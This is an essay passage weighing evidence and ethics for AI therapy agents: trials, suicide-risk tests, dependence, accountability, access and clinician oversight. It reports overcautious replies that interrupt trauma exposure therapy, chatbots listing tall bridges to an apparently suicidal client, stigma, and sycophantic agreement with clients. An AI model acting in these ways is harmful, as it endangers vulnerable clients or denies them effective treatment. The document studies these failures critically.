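The format of the group therapy also favoured Kai. About 20 students shared each 90-minute session, leaving each of them four or five minutes to speak if they divided the time equally. Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week with it, all of it about their own problems. Students in individual therapy might have done better than those in the groups, but many health services offer groups because they cannot afford individual sessions. The trial is directly relevant to a student choosing between Kai and a group of 20, but much less so to one who would otherwise see a therapist alone every week.

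There are other reasons for caution. Shoshani and colleagues ran the trial with Kai's developer, although the assistant who randomised the students had no connection to the company. They describe the trial as pre-registered, but they registered it on 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began. Licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that Kai's software flagged as risky, and Reichman University's announcement of the results, *Therapy at your fingertips*, describes a human support team on duty around the clock. The university also reports the researchers' view that AI is no substitute for human treatment, especially for complex conditions.

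*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that an older four-week trial found Woebot no worse than a clinician-led CBT group at reducing depression. The review also notes that the trial reported no significance tests. Without one, "no worse" means only that the averages looked similar. Woebot's replies were scripted, so the result would not transfer to systems that write their own.

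Limbic, a company that develops AI for mental health services, had 227 people hold live, unscripted sessions with a language model, the same model with Limbic's software added, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two expert clinicians then scored the transcripts for skill in cognitive therapy, without knowing who had conducted each session. Limbic reports in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* that AI can match and exceed the best human performance. Like the therapists' blind ratings of Pi, this result counts against the idea that experts can always see what is missing from AI therapy.

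Yet a therapist's hardest decisions are often about what to do in week six, when the plan from week one has failed, and a transcript of one session does not include them. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes another comparison, in which a language model was similar to human practitioners overall but struggled to apply specific treatment techniques consistently and to adapt to individual needs.

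### What human support adds to online therapy

Online therapy has a longer record of treatment with less therapist involvement. In internet-based CBT, clients read modules and do exercises on a website, and in the guided version a therapist writes to them about once a week. Each week, this takes around 20 minutes per client, or about eight hours for 25 clients. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which guided programmes worked as well as face-to-face therapy across a wide range of disorders. They also cite evidence that human guidance is slightly better than guidance from technology at reducing symptoms and keeping people in the programme.

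"Slightly" suggests that most of the benefit comes from the programme itself. Other research supports this. In routine care, clients who could contact a clinician when they wanted to had results similar to those of clients with scheduled support. Part of the benefit of human support may therefore come from knowing that somebody is available, which takes little of a therapist's time but is lost if no human is involved.

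The Swedish trial tested whether AI could write the weekly message. Of its 263 participants, 88 got feedback from an AI and 88 from one of 13 therapists, ten of whom were psychology students in their final semester. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and changed none. Among people who completed the final questionnaire, social anxiety fell from about 40 points to 28.2 with AI feedback and to 24.2 with human feedback. A statistical model that also used the weekly scores of people who dropped out estimated a difference of 1.15 points in favour of human feedback.

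The university's headline called this almost equal improvement. The researchers had set a stricter test in advance, requiring them to show that AI feedback was at most 3.32 points worse. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.62 points in the AI's favour to 5.91 points against it, so the AI did not pass. In a further analysis, there was about a 79% chance that the difference lies within that margin in either direction, a 17% chance that AI is meaningfully worse, and a 4% chance that it is meaningfully better. The interval is so wide mainly because the team stopped before reaching the planned 480 participants.

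Participants who received feedback did no better than those who worked alone. If human feedback adds nothing to this programme, AI feedback can match it by also adding nothing, so the comparison shows little about whether AI can do a therapist's work. Human feedback may still have a benefit that the trial was too small to detect. Of the 176 people with feedback, 96 (55%) completed the final questionnaire, compared with 20 of the 44 (45%) who worked alone. This would fit with feedback helping people to keep going, but chance could easily produce such a difference in groups of this size.

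Three-quarters of the applicants had rated the treatment as more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback, but those who got AI feedback, or thought they did, had no worse results. The trial's leader, Per Carlbring, concludes that the barrier to AI in treatment may lie more in expectations than in results. He also says that the trial did not test AI operating alone or show that AI can replace psychologists. The psychologist who read the messages did not need to change any, which suggests that the drafts were safe for these clients, but not that they would be safe for clients the trial turned away.

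### Suicide risk

The trials excluded the people whom a therapist's judgement is most likely to save. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded anyone with a significant suicide risk, a recent suicide attempt or severe depression. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students who were acutely suicidal or psychotic. These exclusions have good ethical reasons, but they mean that an AI's average results cannot show how it handles a crisis. Crises can also arise despite screening. Eleven of the Swedish participants (9.8% of those who answered) reported suicidal thoughts on an end-of-treatment questionnaire about negative effects, though the researchers recorded no serious harm that they attributed to the programme.

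The Therabot trial gives a rough idea of how often humans need to step in when an AI provides therapy. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is 28 interventions among 106 users in eight weeks, or about one for every four users. Staff acted only after Therabot had replied, but without monitoring they would not have intervened in any of these cases.

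Moore, Grabb and colleagues tested language models' replies in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025). They described people with different conditions and asked the models questions such as whether they would be willing to work closely with each person. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression, and larger and newer models were not reliably better. The researchers also gave the models things that a client with suicidal thoughts, delusions or another serious problem might say. In one example, a client who has just lost his job asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. A therapist would notice the possible suicide risk, but some chatbots listed bridges. Licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and the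 language models less than 80%.

Those models are now out of date, and an error rate from 2025 is a poor guide to the systems people use today. Rates also vary between models of the same age. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports a test that appeared in February 2026, in which 16 physicians marked 888 answers from four models to 222 medical questions. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. The questions concerned general medicine, women's health and children's health, so these are not error rates for therapy, and GPT-4o has since had several successors. Because safety varies between models, a clinic would need results for the exact system it plans to use, and new results whenever the developer updates it.

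More caution is not always safer, as the title of *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) suggests. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, clients describe a traumatic event repeatedly until the memory becomes less distressing. The treatment is meant to be upsetting, so a model that responds to every sign of distress with comfort or a hotline number would interrupt it just as it starts to work. Before a model can treat serious conditions, it must learn to distinguish distress that is part of getting better from distress that signals danger, as a good therapist does.

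### Delusions, agreement and dependence

Therapists disagree with clients when doing so helps the client, whereas language models tend to go along with what users say. For most users, this makes the advice too flattering to be of much use, but for someone who is losing touch with reality, agreement can be dangerous. Raters who compared AI-written messages with therapists' messages in online CBT judged them similar in quality but found the AI's messages generic, at times too empathetic and not challenging enough.

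Diel, Torous, Cuijpers and colleagues reviewed 119 papers in August 2026, according to SmarterArticles, and catalogued 22 types of mental health harm from language-model chatbots. They called the conceptual work on harms speculative and found that it is still unclear how often chatbots agree excessively with users and how this affects them.

In early 2026 the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms were influenced by talking to AI, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes these 31 as having met someone who uses AI for mental health purposes, which is a much weaker claim. About 62% of respondents considered "AI psychosis" a misleading term for a concerning phenomenon. Ninety-three volunteers from a specialist society cannot show how common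 AI-influenced beliefs or symptoms are among patients, still less among AI users.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures indicate how many people in trouble could be affected by the quality of ChatGPT's replies. They don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many of these people would have been in trouble without it and some may have been better off for having talked to it.

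Dependence is harder to recognise because it looks like engagement. In the Kai trial, lonely students wrote about 2,490 words a week to the agent, about twice as many as students who were not lonely (1,217). Their heavier use went along with greater improvement over 12 weeks. Compared with the waiting list, Kai lowered anxiety by 2.9 points among lonelier students and by 1.1 among less lonely ones. About 76% of Kai's users wanted to continue after the trial, against 58% of the group members. That difference could reflect satisfaction or dependence.

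Researchers would need to know whether lonely users were seeing more or fewer people six months later to tell the two apart. Shoshani and colleagues warn that strong attachment to an agent may deepen loneliness over time, and they designed Kai's exercises to draw users' attention to the people in their lives. Shi and colleagues found that preferences shifted towards chatbots over a month, a change that would harm people if they then stopped confiding in friends.

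### Harm and dropout in human therapy

An AI that harms some clients could still be the safer choice if human therapists harm more of them. Robert Levenson, another contributor to the American Academy's volume, argues that people tend to give terrible events too much weight and to ignore how often they happen. He expects AI to miss some suicides and asks how its rate would compare with human therapists' rate.

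Human therapy also fails some clients. Michael Lambert, who has studied therapy outcomes for decades, estimates that 5% to 10% of adult clients end treatment worse than they began, and therapists often fail to notice. In 2012 Swift and Greenberg combined 669 studies and found that about one client in five drops out. In the Kai trial, 39% of users were no longer active by week 12, while 28% of the group members attended fewer than ten of their 12 sessions. People leave software more easily because they don't have to face anyone. But some Kai users may have stopped because they felt better, and the group's attendance figures include anyone who came only out of politeness.

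The Swedish trial allows a more direct comparison because both groups followed the same programme. Participants reported an average of 4.4 negative effects out of a possible 20 with AI feedback and 3.7 with human feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most were effects such as increased anxiety, which is common when people confront what they fear. Moore's figures come closest to comparing errors. The therapists did better than the AI, but still responded inappropriately about 7% of the time.

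All of these studies are too small to detect rare disasters. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* compared a generative version of Woebot with the scripted one, and gave the generative version to 81 people for two weeks. Even if none of the 81 had come to harm, the true rate of harm could still have been almost 4%. If one client in 1,000 attempts suicide during treatment with a therapist, and the rate with an AI is twice as high, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than 70 times the number who used Kai.

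## Ethical arguments for and against replacing human therapists

Weizenbaum would have objected to an AI therapist even if trials large enough to detect rare disasters had found it as safe and effective as a human one. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he had little doubt that therapy chatbots were technically feasible, but he called using them "immoral". Colby dismissed this as "pseudo-moralizing" and replied that it would be immoral to pass up what the technology could do. Ranisch and Meier (2026), in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy*, trace this dispute and find the same two positions in current bioethics, where one side judges therapy partly by the relationship between the people in it and the other by whether the patient gets better.

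### Whether care requires someone who cares

Weizenbaum held that computers ought not to replace humans in any function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding and love". Therapy involves all three, so on his view a computer should not do it even if patients recover. This is closer to a conviction than an argument, because it doesn't explain what a patient who recovers this way has lost.

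*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) offers an explanation based on what empathy does in a clinic. For example, a patient anxiously mentions a recurring headache and waits to see how the physician reacts. If the physician responds to the worry, the patient tells the rest of the story. Patients are also more likely to follow a treatment when they think the physician is genuinely worried about them, and people with cancer cope better if they felt the physician was emotionally present when they heard the diagnosis.

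Montemayor and colleagues argue that the benefit in each case depends on another person's attention at that moment. The clinician's feelings respond to the patient's, which helps the clinician imagine the patient's situation and notice what matters in it. An AI may recognise emotions accurately, but it has no feelings to respond with and no wish to help, so it can attend to the right thing only by accident. They conclude that empathic AI is impossible and that imitating empathy misleads people who need real empathy.

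A comment quoted in *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube comments about AI and therapy, suggests what AI therapy might lack. When a client described their childhood, their therapist said in horror that no child should have to go through that. The client says this horror "is what really started helping me heal". Someone who grew up thinking their childhood was normal can learn from another adult's horror that it was not. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but its sentence is weaker evidence because it would probably write something sympathetic about almost any childhood.

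The main objection is that clients benefit from feeling understood, whatever produces that feeling. Colby thought a program needed only to "deliver the requisite simulated conversational goods". The clinical evidence that Montemayor and colleagues cite is compatible with this, because it concerns what patients perceived. A physician who convincingly acted worried might have had the same effect as one who was. Montemayor and colleagues even accept that the person giving empathy may need no particular inner experience, and that the clinical benefits require the patient to feel understood.

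According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the research, people who say that AI cannot be empathic because it cannot feel are applying a stricter standard than health care normally does. Empathy in health care usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and an AI could plausibly do both. *In praise of empathic AI* cites a comparison in which health professionals preferred ChatGPT's bedside manner to that of physicians answering medical questions on Reddit. The raters had not asked the questions themselves, so their ratings don't show how the answers would have felt to someone who was ill.

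Montemayor and colleagues reply that patients respond to the clinician's attention, which an AI can't provide. But blind ratings of written answers suggest that clients often can't tell attention from a good imitation. Defenders of human therapy could make a stronger argument about what happens after the conversation. Concern leads people to do things that are not in the treatment plan. For example, a therapist who is worried about a client on Friday may phone her on Monday without being told to. A company could make its AI agent check on clients too, so therapists may not keep this advantage, but the company would have to build in what a concerned person does unprompted.

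Therapists can also fail to care. In *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?*, Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren (2026) imagine a therapist who makes fun of clients outside sessions. They argue that this is worse than a machine's indifference, because the therapist is a moral agent who treats clients with disrespect, whereas the machine only fails to treat them with respect. Their point is that AI should be compared with the therapists clients actually get, and they don't present it as an argument for AI therapy.

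The empathy argument shows that an agent lacks something many therapists have, but not that every treatment needs it. A man who wants to stop avoiding lifts may need little more than a good plan and some encouragement, whereas someone describing childhood abuse for the first time may need a person to hear it. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep human therapists available, especially for clients whose treatment depends on being heard, but a poor reason to stop the man who avoids lifts from using an agent.

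Weizenbaum's stronger claim, that substitution is wrong even when the client recovers, is harder to defend. If the client knew they were using software, chose it and got better, it is hard to say who was wronged. Other people are the most likely to be harmed. Montemayor and colleagues worry that calling software empathic will lower what everyone expects from human care, while health systems are under pressure to pay for fewer hours of it. The objection then becomes one about fairness and money, which requires different evidence.

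### Who answers for the agent

Clients tell therapists things they have told nobody else, and let them influence decisions about marriages, jobs and medication. This trust is reasonable partly because a therapist who breaks a confidence can face a lawsuit or lose their licence. Nobody can discipline an AI system in this way, and it has no career or reputation to protect. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026) similarly argues that even a model with the full record of what a patient said has "nothing at stake" in the outcome. The society's work group concludes that a qualified human professional must keep final responsibility for clinical decisions.

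One could object that the agent doesn't need anything at stake as long as its maker does. Patients harmed by a drug, for example, can sue the manufacturer. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, takes this position in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume. He argues that developers and the organisations that offer the agent to clients should be accountable for it, and liable for harm caused by negligence or unsafe design.

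In some ways a company that provides AI therapy would be easier to hold responsible than a human therapist. It can usually pay more compensation. It can also keep a complete record of every conversation, whereas a client who complains about a therapist often has only their own account to set against the therapist's notes. When the company finds a dangerous fault, it can fix the problem for all its clients at once.

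At present, though, clients often can't tell who would be accountable to them if they were harmed. Suppose a clinic offers an app that runs on another company's language model. An update to the model changes how the app responds to hints of self-harm, and a client is hurt. The model's developer says it sold a general tool. The app company says it tested the previous version. The clinic says it relied on the app company's assurances, and the clinician who recommended the app says they never saw the conversation. All four may be telling the truth. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications* says it is currently unclear "who remains responsible when something goes wrong".

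Companies can also avoid responsibility by how they describe a product, and some call theirs coaching or general support. Psychotherapy Notes' *An AI therapist can't really do therapy* points out that in most US states licensed therapists must put people's safety ahead of confidentiality when there is a risk of suicide or child abuse, while coaches and other unlicensed helpers may have no such duty. If an agent is not a therapist, these duties may not apply, and the law may do little to keep its conversations confidential. General assistants are even further from any duty of care because their makers did not build them for therapy. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes an "accountability gap" when people use these assistants in place of care.

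Confidentiality is a particular problem for companies. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren cite a study of 578 mental health apps, 44% of which shared personal health information with third parties. Most of the apps were probably not AI agents, but an agent collects much more intimate material than a mood tracker. A careless company could also expose everyone who has ever used its product, far more people than the few dozen clients a therapist may expose by being careless with files. But a well-protected agent could be more private than a therapist, because no person would need to know what the client said.

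A company could therefore answer for an agent if the law or a contract made one party responsible to the client, whichever company paid in the end. Two differences between agents and therapists would remain. The first is that a therapist can explain to a client why she said something last week, whereas an agent generates a new explanation that may not be the reason for its earlier reply. The second is loyalty, since therapists are supposed to end treatment when it stops helping, but a subscription service earns money for as long as clients keep talking. Therapists in private practice also earn money for as long as treatment continues, but conscience restrains them, and they can lose their licence for prolonging treatment for the fee. A company that could lose its permission to operate would have a similar reason for restraint.

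The argument from responsibility is therefore strong against agents that nobody is accountable for, which currently include general assistants that people use as therapists. It is much weaker against an agent whose provider accepts the duties of a clinic.

### What a client has to know

Jana Sedlakova and Manuel Trachsel of the University of Zurich argued in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2023 that a conversational AI cannot be an equal partner in conversation the way a human therapist can. As quoted in Psychotherapy Notes, they say that it "simulates having a therapeutic conversation, but it does not have any". They wanted to limit its role to specific functions. If they are right, a client who believes they are having a therapeutic conversation has misunderstood the treatment, so their consent to it has little value.

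Clients must at least know that no person is writing the replies. Jacobson would go further and ask users to demonstrate that they understand this. Clients also need to be told things that a human therapist's client can usually take for granted, such as who can read the conversation, whether anyone will act if they are in danger, and how well the agent works for people with their problem. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's work group adds that patients need a real opportunity to decline, which means having another source of care.

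If an AI therapist writes "I feel your pain", the sentence is false even if the client is fully informed. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* calls such replies untruthful, however well worded, because the AI does not share any experience. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, says that a system that pretends to care is deceptive, and therefore problematic unless the benefit is large enough to make up for it.

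The usual answer is that people who know the truth are not deceived. Litwack (2024), a philosopher and practising psychotherapist, expects clients generally to understand that the program is not sentient. An actor who weeps on stage is not lying to the audience. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) reports a similar view that an illusion is not necessarily wrong if users know about it and go along with it, for example as entertainment. It also reports Marchegiani's argument that "deception" may be the wrong word, since deceiving someone normally requires intending to mislead them. For Marchegiani, the main problem is that users form false beliefs about the AI and make worse decisions as a result.

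The comparison with the theatre works less well for therapy. A play ends after two hours, and the audience doesn't ask the actors for advice about their own lives. Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who also contributed to the American Academy volume, says that a disclaimer can state that a chatbot isn't a person while everything else about the experience suggests that it is. People can also know that they are talking to a program and not act on that knowledge. Weizenbaum's secretary knew what ELIZA was and still wanted to be alone with it.

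A practical test is whether clients would decide differently if they remembered that the agent feels no concern for them. A woman who enjoys an agent's kind tone, and would make the same choices if it wrote more drily, has not been misled in any way that matters. But if she puts off seeing a doctor because "it would tell me if it was worried", she is relying on a concern that does not exist, even though she knows she is talking to a machine. A notice at the start of the first session won't help her much, so the agent would need to correct the belief when it appears.

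In a column from October 2025, Sedlakova suggests thinking of conversational AI as a fictional character instead of a digital therapist. A novelist can write a kind character without lying, because the reader knows what fiction is. This could justify some warmth in an agent's replies, such as "I've been thinking about you." It can't justify everything an agent says, because the client will act on some of it in real life. If an agent says "you can safely stop taking these tablets," that is advice, and someone has to be responsible for it. The idea also depends on clients being able to tell fiction from reality, which a person in a psychotic episode may be unable to do.

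Developers can easily avoid much of the dishonesty by training an agent to prefer comments on the client's situation, such as "That sounds exhausting," which may be true, over claims about itself, such as "I'm heartbroken for you." They may lose little by doing so. Psychotherapy Notes describes a Korean study in which users who saw a real human image on a chatbot and thought it had feelings of its own were less open with it.

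Montemayor and colleagues also think it may be acceptable for competent adults who know they are using AI to get feedback on their emotions from something like a "smart journal", and even to do CBT exercises with it. They reject calling this empathy, and they reject giving people with dementia an artificial companion they will think is real, even if it makes them less lonely. The argument from honesty is therefore mostly about design and labelling. It rules out agents for clients who can't understand that they are talking to an AI, and agents whose makers rely on clients forgetting that they are.

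### The case for letting people use agents

The argument from access starts with how few people get treatment. The World Health Organization reported in 2022 that 71% of people with psychosis worldwide receive no mental health services. For depression, Santomauro and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2024 that only about 9% of people with major depressive disorder received minimally adequate treatment in 2021, and only about 27% even in high-income countries. That standard is low, requiring roughly a month of medication with four doctor visits, or eight sessions of talking treatment.

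Colby argued that the need for mental health care "will always outstrip the manpower". For example, in a country of 10 million people where one in ten would benefit from 12 sessions of therapy a year, therapists would have to provide 12 million sessions. A therapist who sees 25 clients a week for 44 weeks provides 1,100 sessions, so the country would need about 10,900 therapists, or 109 per 100,000 people. According to the World Health Organization, the median country has about 13 mental health workers of every kind per 100,000. Training more therapists would help, but few countries could train eight times as many within the lifetime of people who are depressed now.

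More therapists would also not help people who don't want to confide in a person. A participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, wanted to keep certain things from a human doctor for fear of being judged. In a 2021 Turkish survey described by Psychotherapy Notes, about 55% of respondents said they would prefer an AI therapist to a human one, partly because they could talk comfortably about embarrassing experiences. Some of them preferred the AI even though they thought a human would protect their data better. This share is much higher than in the American and German studies, so it may reflect the sample or the question more than people in general. But the argument holds even if only some people feel this way. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren mention others whom more therapists might not help, such as people whose community would think less of them for seeking help,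 and clients who exhaust the patience of human therapists.

A ban on autonomous therapy agents would not increase the number of therapists. It would mainly restrict developers who openly offer therapy, whom regulators could instead require to test their products. General assistants would still respond to people who describe panic attacks. The ban could therefore push people from the products that regulators can most easily check towards ones that were not built for therapy.

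Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum (2026), in *Against What Standard?*, a reply in the same issue as Ranisch and Meier's commentary, say that regulators wrongly compare AI therapists with skilled clinicians whom most patients never see, and wrongly demand perfection from AI while tolerating human errors. Societies license therapists without systematically tracking how their clients fare. Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum want regulators to compare an agent with what the patient would otherwise get, which may be a waiting list or nothing, and to count the harm of keeping a useful agent from people who need it.

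The strongest form of the argument for allowing AI therapy assumes an adult who cannot afford or reach a therapist, understands what the AI system is, and has a problem for which using it is better on balance than going without. Stopping her from using it would make her worse off and would not get her a therapist. Anyone who wants to stop her needs to show that one of these claims is false or that her choice harms someone else.

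Often one of them is false. The third depends on evidence about a particular agent and a particular problem. Therabot's better results than a waiting list support it for conditions like those in the trial, but are little evidence about others. Frances, in *Warning*, expects chatbots to be useful for most people with everyday problems or milder disorders, and dangerous for a minority with conditions such as psychosis, bipolar disorder and eating disorders. *The Problem of Atypicality* (2025), a paper by philosophers and a psychiatry researcher, gives a reason for this, while accepting that language models could at first sight widen access and reduce stigma and cost. A model's replies reflect what is typical in its training data, and a reply that is harmless to most readers can be unsafe for someone who interprets it unusually.

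This weakens the argument from the treatment gap. The 71% of people with psychosis who go untreated are among those an autonomous agent is least suited to treat, so they should not be counted among the people it could help. The case for agents rests mainly on the very large number of people with untreated depression and anxiety, though some of them will be suicidal and should be excluded too. For the rest, the argument is hard to answer, because a person with mild depression and no prospect of seeing a therapist gains little from a rule that protects her from an imperfect substitute.

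### Human care for the rich, machines for the poor

Her choice could still affect other people. Şerife Tekin, a philosopher who writes on psychiatry, predicts that chatbots will lead to a "two-tier" system, according to the blog post *Responding to: Does AI know you better than you know yourself?*. If an agent costs a fraction of what a therapist does, insurers and public services will offer it to people who cannot pay for a therapist, while people with money will keep seeing humans. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications* expected cost pressure to bring this about gradually. One said that something introduced as support "could slowly take the place of real human care".

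One reply to the objection that AI therapy would create a two-tier system is that two tiers already exist, and people in the lower one get no care. Suppose 100 people in a town need therapy. Thirty pay for a therapist, 20 see one through the public health service, and 50 get nothing. If an AI agent helps those 50, nobody loses, and the gap between the best and worst treated shrinks. Withholding the agent because the other 50 have human therapists would not make the town any fairer to the people who go without.

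The worry is that the health service may then decide the 20 people with therapists can use the agent too, and spend the savings elsewhere. Those 20 would lose their therapists, and only whoever receives the money would gain. This is replacement in the strict sense. The fairness argument against it is strong, but it is a weak argument against giving the agent to the 50. Anyone who treats the two as one policy will either deny help to the 50 or overlook what happens to the 20.

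In practice, the two are hard to separate. Once everyone in the town has some kind of treatment, the shortage of therapists looks less urgent, and politicians have less reason to pay for more. Clients may also ask for less, as the experiments in *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI* suggest. A health service could guard against this by keeping people on the waiting list while they use an agent and spending any savings on therapists for those with the greatest need. But a later government could end both measures, and the people who depend on them have little political power.

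Turkle goes further and rejects her colleagues' claim that AI is necessary because there are no people to do the work. She argues that if the money going into generative AI and mental health were available for other purposes, it could train "an army of mental health professionals" and rebuild places where people meet. This is a good argument about public money but a weaker one about private investment, because an investor who doesn't fund a chatbot company will probably fund something else, and a government would have to tax the money to spend it on therapists. The general assistants that many people use would exist anyway.

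Another objection concerns respect. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren argue that patients are owed a certain kind of treatment because they are patients, and that meeting a machine in a time of desperate need may be disrespectful in itself. But they say the same of making people with mental health problems wait. They conclude that replacing humans may harm patients' dignity, while adding AI to human care need not. On their argument, when no human is available there are reasons both for and against using AI, and the patient seems the best person to decide whether the machine or the wait is more insulting.

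The tiers may also differ from those Tekin predicts. If agents become better than average therapists at some treatments, the poor may get good care for those problems, and the rich will buy a therapist and an agent together. Care would then be unequal mostly in the treatments where a human matters most, which are often for the most serious conditions. A health service with few therapists could reduce this inequality by reserving them for patients who need those treatments, whatever their income, and offering agents first to people with milder problems who are willing to use them.

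Fairness is therefore a reason to limit what insurers and health services may do. They should not take away someone's therapist because an AI agent is cheaper, or count a person as treated because they have an app. It is a much weaker reason to limit what individuals may use, particularly those the health service has already failed.

### What a majority can settle

YouGov asked Americans about their own therapy, and 66% said they would be uncomfortable with an AI therapist. Someone could answer "very uncomfortable" and not object to a neighbour using one, so the result doesn't show that most Americans want AI therapists banned. Many people would hate to discuss their marriage in front of a group of strangers, but that doesn't make group therapy wrong. If the poll is representative of American adults, the 23% who would be comfortable amount to about 60 million people.

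A majority in favour of AI would not override the minority's claim to a human therapist either. If 80% of participants in the German choice experiment had preferred the AI, instead of 8.1%, the other 20% would have had as good a claim as they do now. User satisfaction also doesn't establish that a treatment works. The American Academy volume cites a survey in which 80% found ChatGPT an effective alternative to in-person therapy, and notes that this measures satisfaction, not clinical effectiveness.

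Public opinion matters more in decisions about shared money. Taxpayers and people who pay insurance premiums may reasonably decide that their health service should employ human therapists even if agents are cheaper, as they might decide to keep a rural hospital open. Surveys also help with planning, because if most people would refuse an agent, a service that replaces its therapists with one will treat fewer people, however well the agent performed with volunteers.

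The reasons people give matter more than how many people share them. Many of YouGov's respondents feared harmful advice and loss of privacy. These would be serious risks even if only one respondent had mentioned them, and researchers can check them. Someone who simply feels that talking to a machine is wrong has good reason to refuse it for themselves, but not for anyone else unless they can say who is harmed.

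At the moment, companies alone make many of the decisions about what agents may do. Tech Policy Press' *We need political philosophy for mental health chatbots* argues that rules designed for meetings between doctors and patients cannot govern products that work under the conditions of medicine without its institutions. It cites the uneven response so far, in which one chatbot company withdrew from the UK and California acted alone, and asks whether good rules can be just if they come from the wrong process. When a company decides how an agent will respond to millions of people who mention suicide, it is making a public decision, so the public has a claim to take part. A poll is a poor way to involve them, because most respondents have never thought about the question and hear no arguments on either side. An assembly of citizens who spent several days with clients, clinicians and developers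 would be better informed.

Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist who contributed to the American Academy volume, thinks such debates are a distraction. He regards the disagreement over empathy and technology as a clash of first principles that no evidence can resolve, and would rather ask whether a particular tool reduces a particular patient's symptoms at a reasonable cost. He is right that evidence won't settle what Weizenbaum and Colby disagreed about. But people also disagree about what counts as a good result, and measuring only symptoms in a trial favors one view. Turkle says human therapists don't necessarily aim for a client to leave the session happier, and try instead to develop a capacity for relationships and resilience.

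Letting each adult choose is a reasonable way to handle disagreement about what therapy is for, because nobody has to accept someone else's answer. This works only if clients have a real choice, which they don't if they can see an AI agent today but would have to wait five months for a therapist they can't afford. The argument also doesn't apply to people who can't judge for themselves, such as someone in a psychotic episode or a young child. Turkle thinks young children should not use AI that presents itself as a companion. They are still learning from other people what a relationship is, and she doubts that a chatbot can teach them.

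## What a human in the loop has to do

A clinic that makes a clinician responsible for an AI agent still has to decide how the clinician supervises its conversations. The clinician can approve every reply, watch live, read transcripts afterwards, or wait for alerts. The choice determines which mistakes the clinician can stop and how many clinicians the clinic needs.

### What a clinician can catch, and how late

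When a clinician approves every reply, the agent only writes drafts. The clinician reads each draft alongside the client's message, then sends, edits or rejects it. An attentive clinician can stop almost any bad reply, such as the lists of tall bridges that some models gave a man who had just lost his job. But the client has to wait until a clinician is at work. Clinicians who approve one reply at a time may also miss a problem that builds up slowly. For example, if an agent spends six weeks agreeing with a man that his wife is to blame for everything, each reply may look harmless.

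A clinician monitoring live watches conversations on a screen while the agent replies without waiting for approval, and can break in or take over. The clinician and client see a bad reply at the same time, so the clinician can't prevent it but can correct it within a minute or so. The correction fails if the client reads the reply and closes the app first.

Reading transcripts afterwards is too slow for a crisis. If a clinician reads them every morning at nine, a message waits about 12 hours on average. If nobody works at weekends, one sent at 10 a.m. on Friday waits 71 hours. But a transcript shows the whole conversation, and the clinician can compare it with last month's. She can notice that the agent has never disagreed with the client, or that the client now writes to it every night, and she can change its instructions or ask him to come in.

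On-call clinicians rely on software that scans conversations and alerts them to possible danger. They can respond within minutes at any hour, but only to what the software flags. If a client hides his intentions, or expresses them in a way the software doesn't recognise, the clinician gets no alert. On-call clinicians are therefore in the loop for flagged conversations, but whether they are for the rest depends on whether they can open the transcripts and have time to read them.

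### The hours for 1,000 clients

In a hypothetical clinic, an AI agent has 1,000 clients. Every week each client sends it 20 messages and gets 20 replies. The client's messages average 15 words and the agent's 57, about the length of the AI's messages in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Clinicians read 240 words a minute and work 37.5 hours a week. The hours below cover only oversight, not time spent helping a client in danger.

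With weekly sessions and no agent, the clinic would need 40 therapists with 25 clients each, working a total of 1,500 hours a week. A guided online programme would take 333 hours, at about 20 minutes per client.

An exchange (a client's message and the agent's reply) is 72 words long and takes 18 seconds to read, so reading all 20,000 takes 100 hours. Approval takes longer because the clinician also has to think and sometimes rewrite, so the table uses a minute per reply. The figure for live watching is based on the assumptions that each client talks to the agent for an hour a week and that a clinician follows five conversations at once.

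| Arrangement | Hours a week | Full-time clinicians | Hours a week with cover day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly sessions, no agent | 1,500 | 40 | – |
| Guided online programme, no agent | 333 | 8.9 | – |
| Approving every reply | 333 | 8.9 | 504 |
| Watching live | 200 | 5.3 | 336 |
| Reading every transcript afterwards | 100 | 2.7 | – |
| On call for alerts | 6 | 0.2 | 168 |

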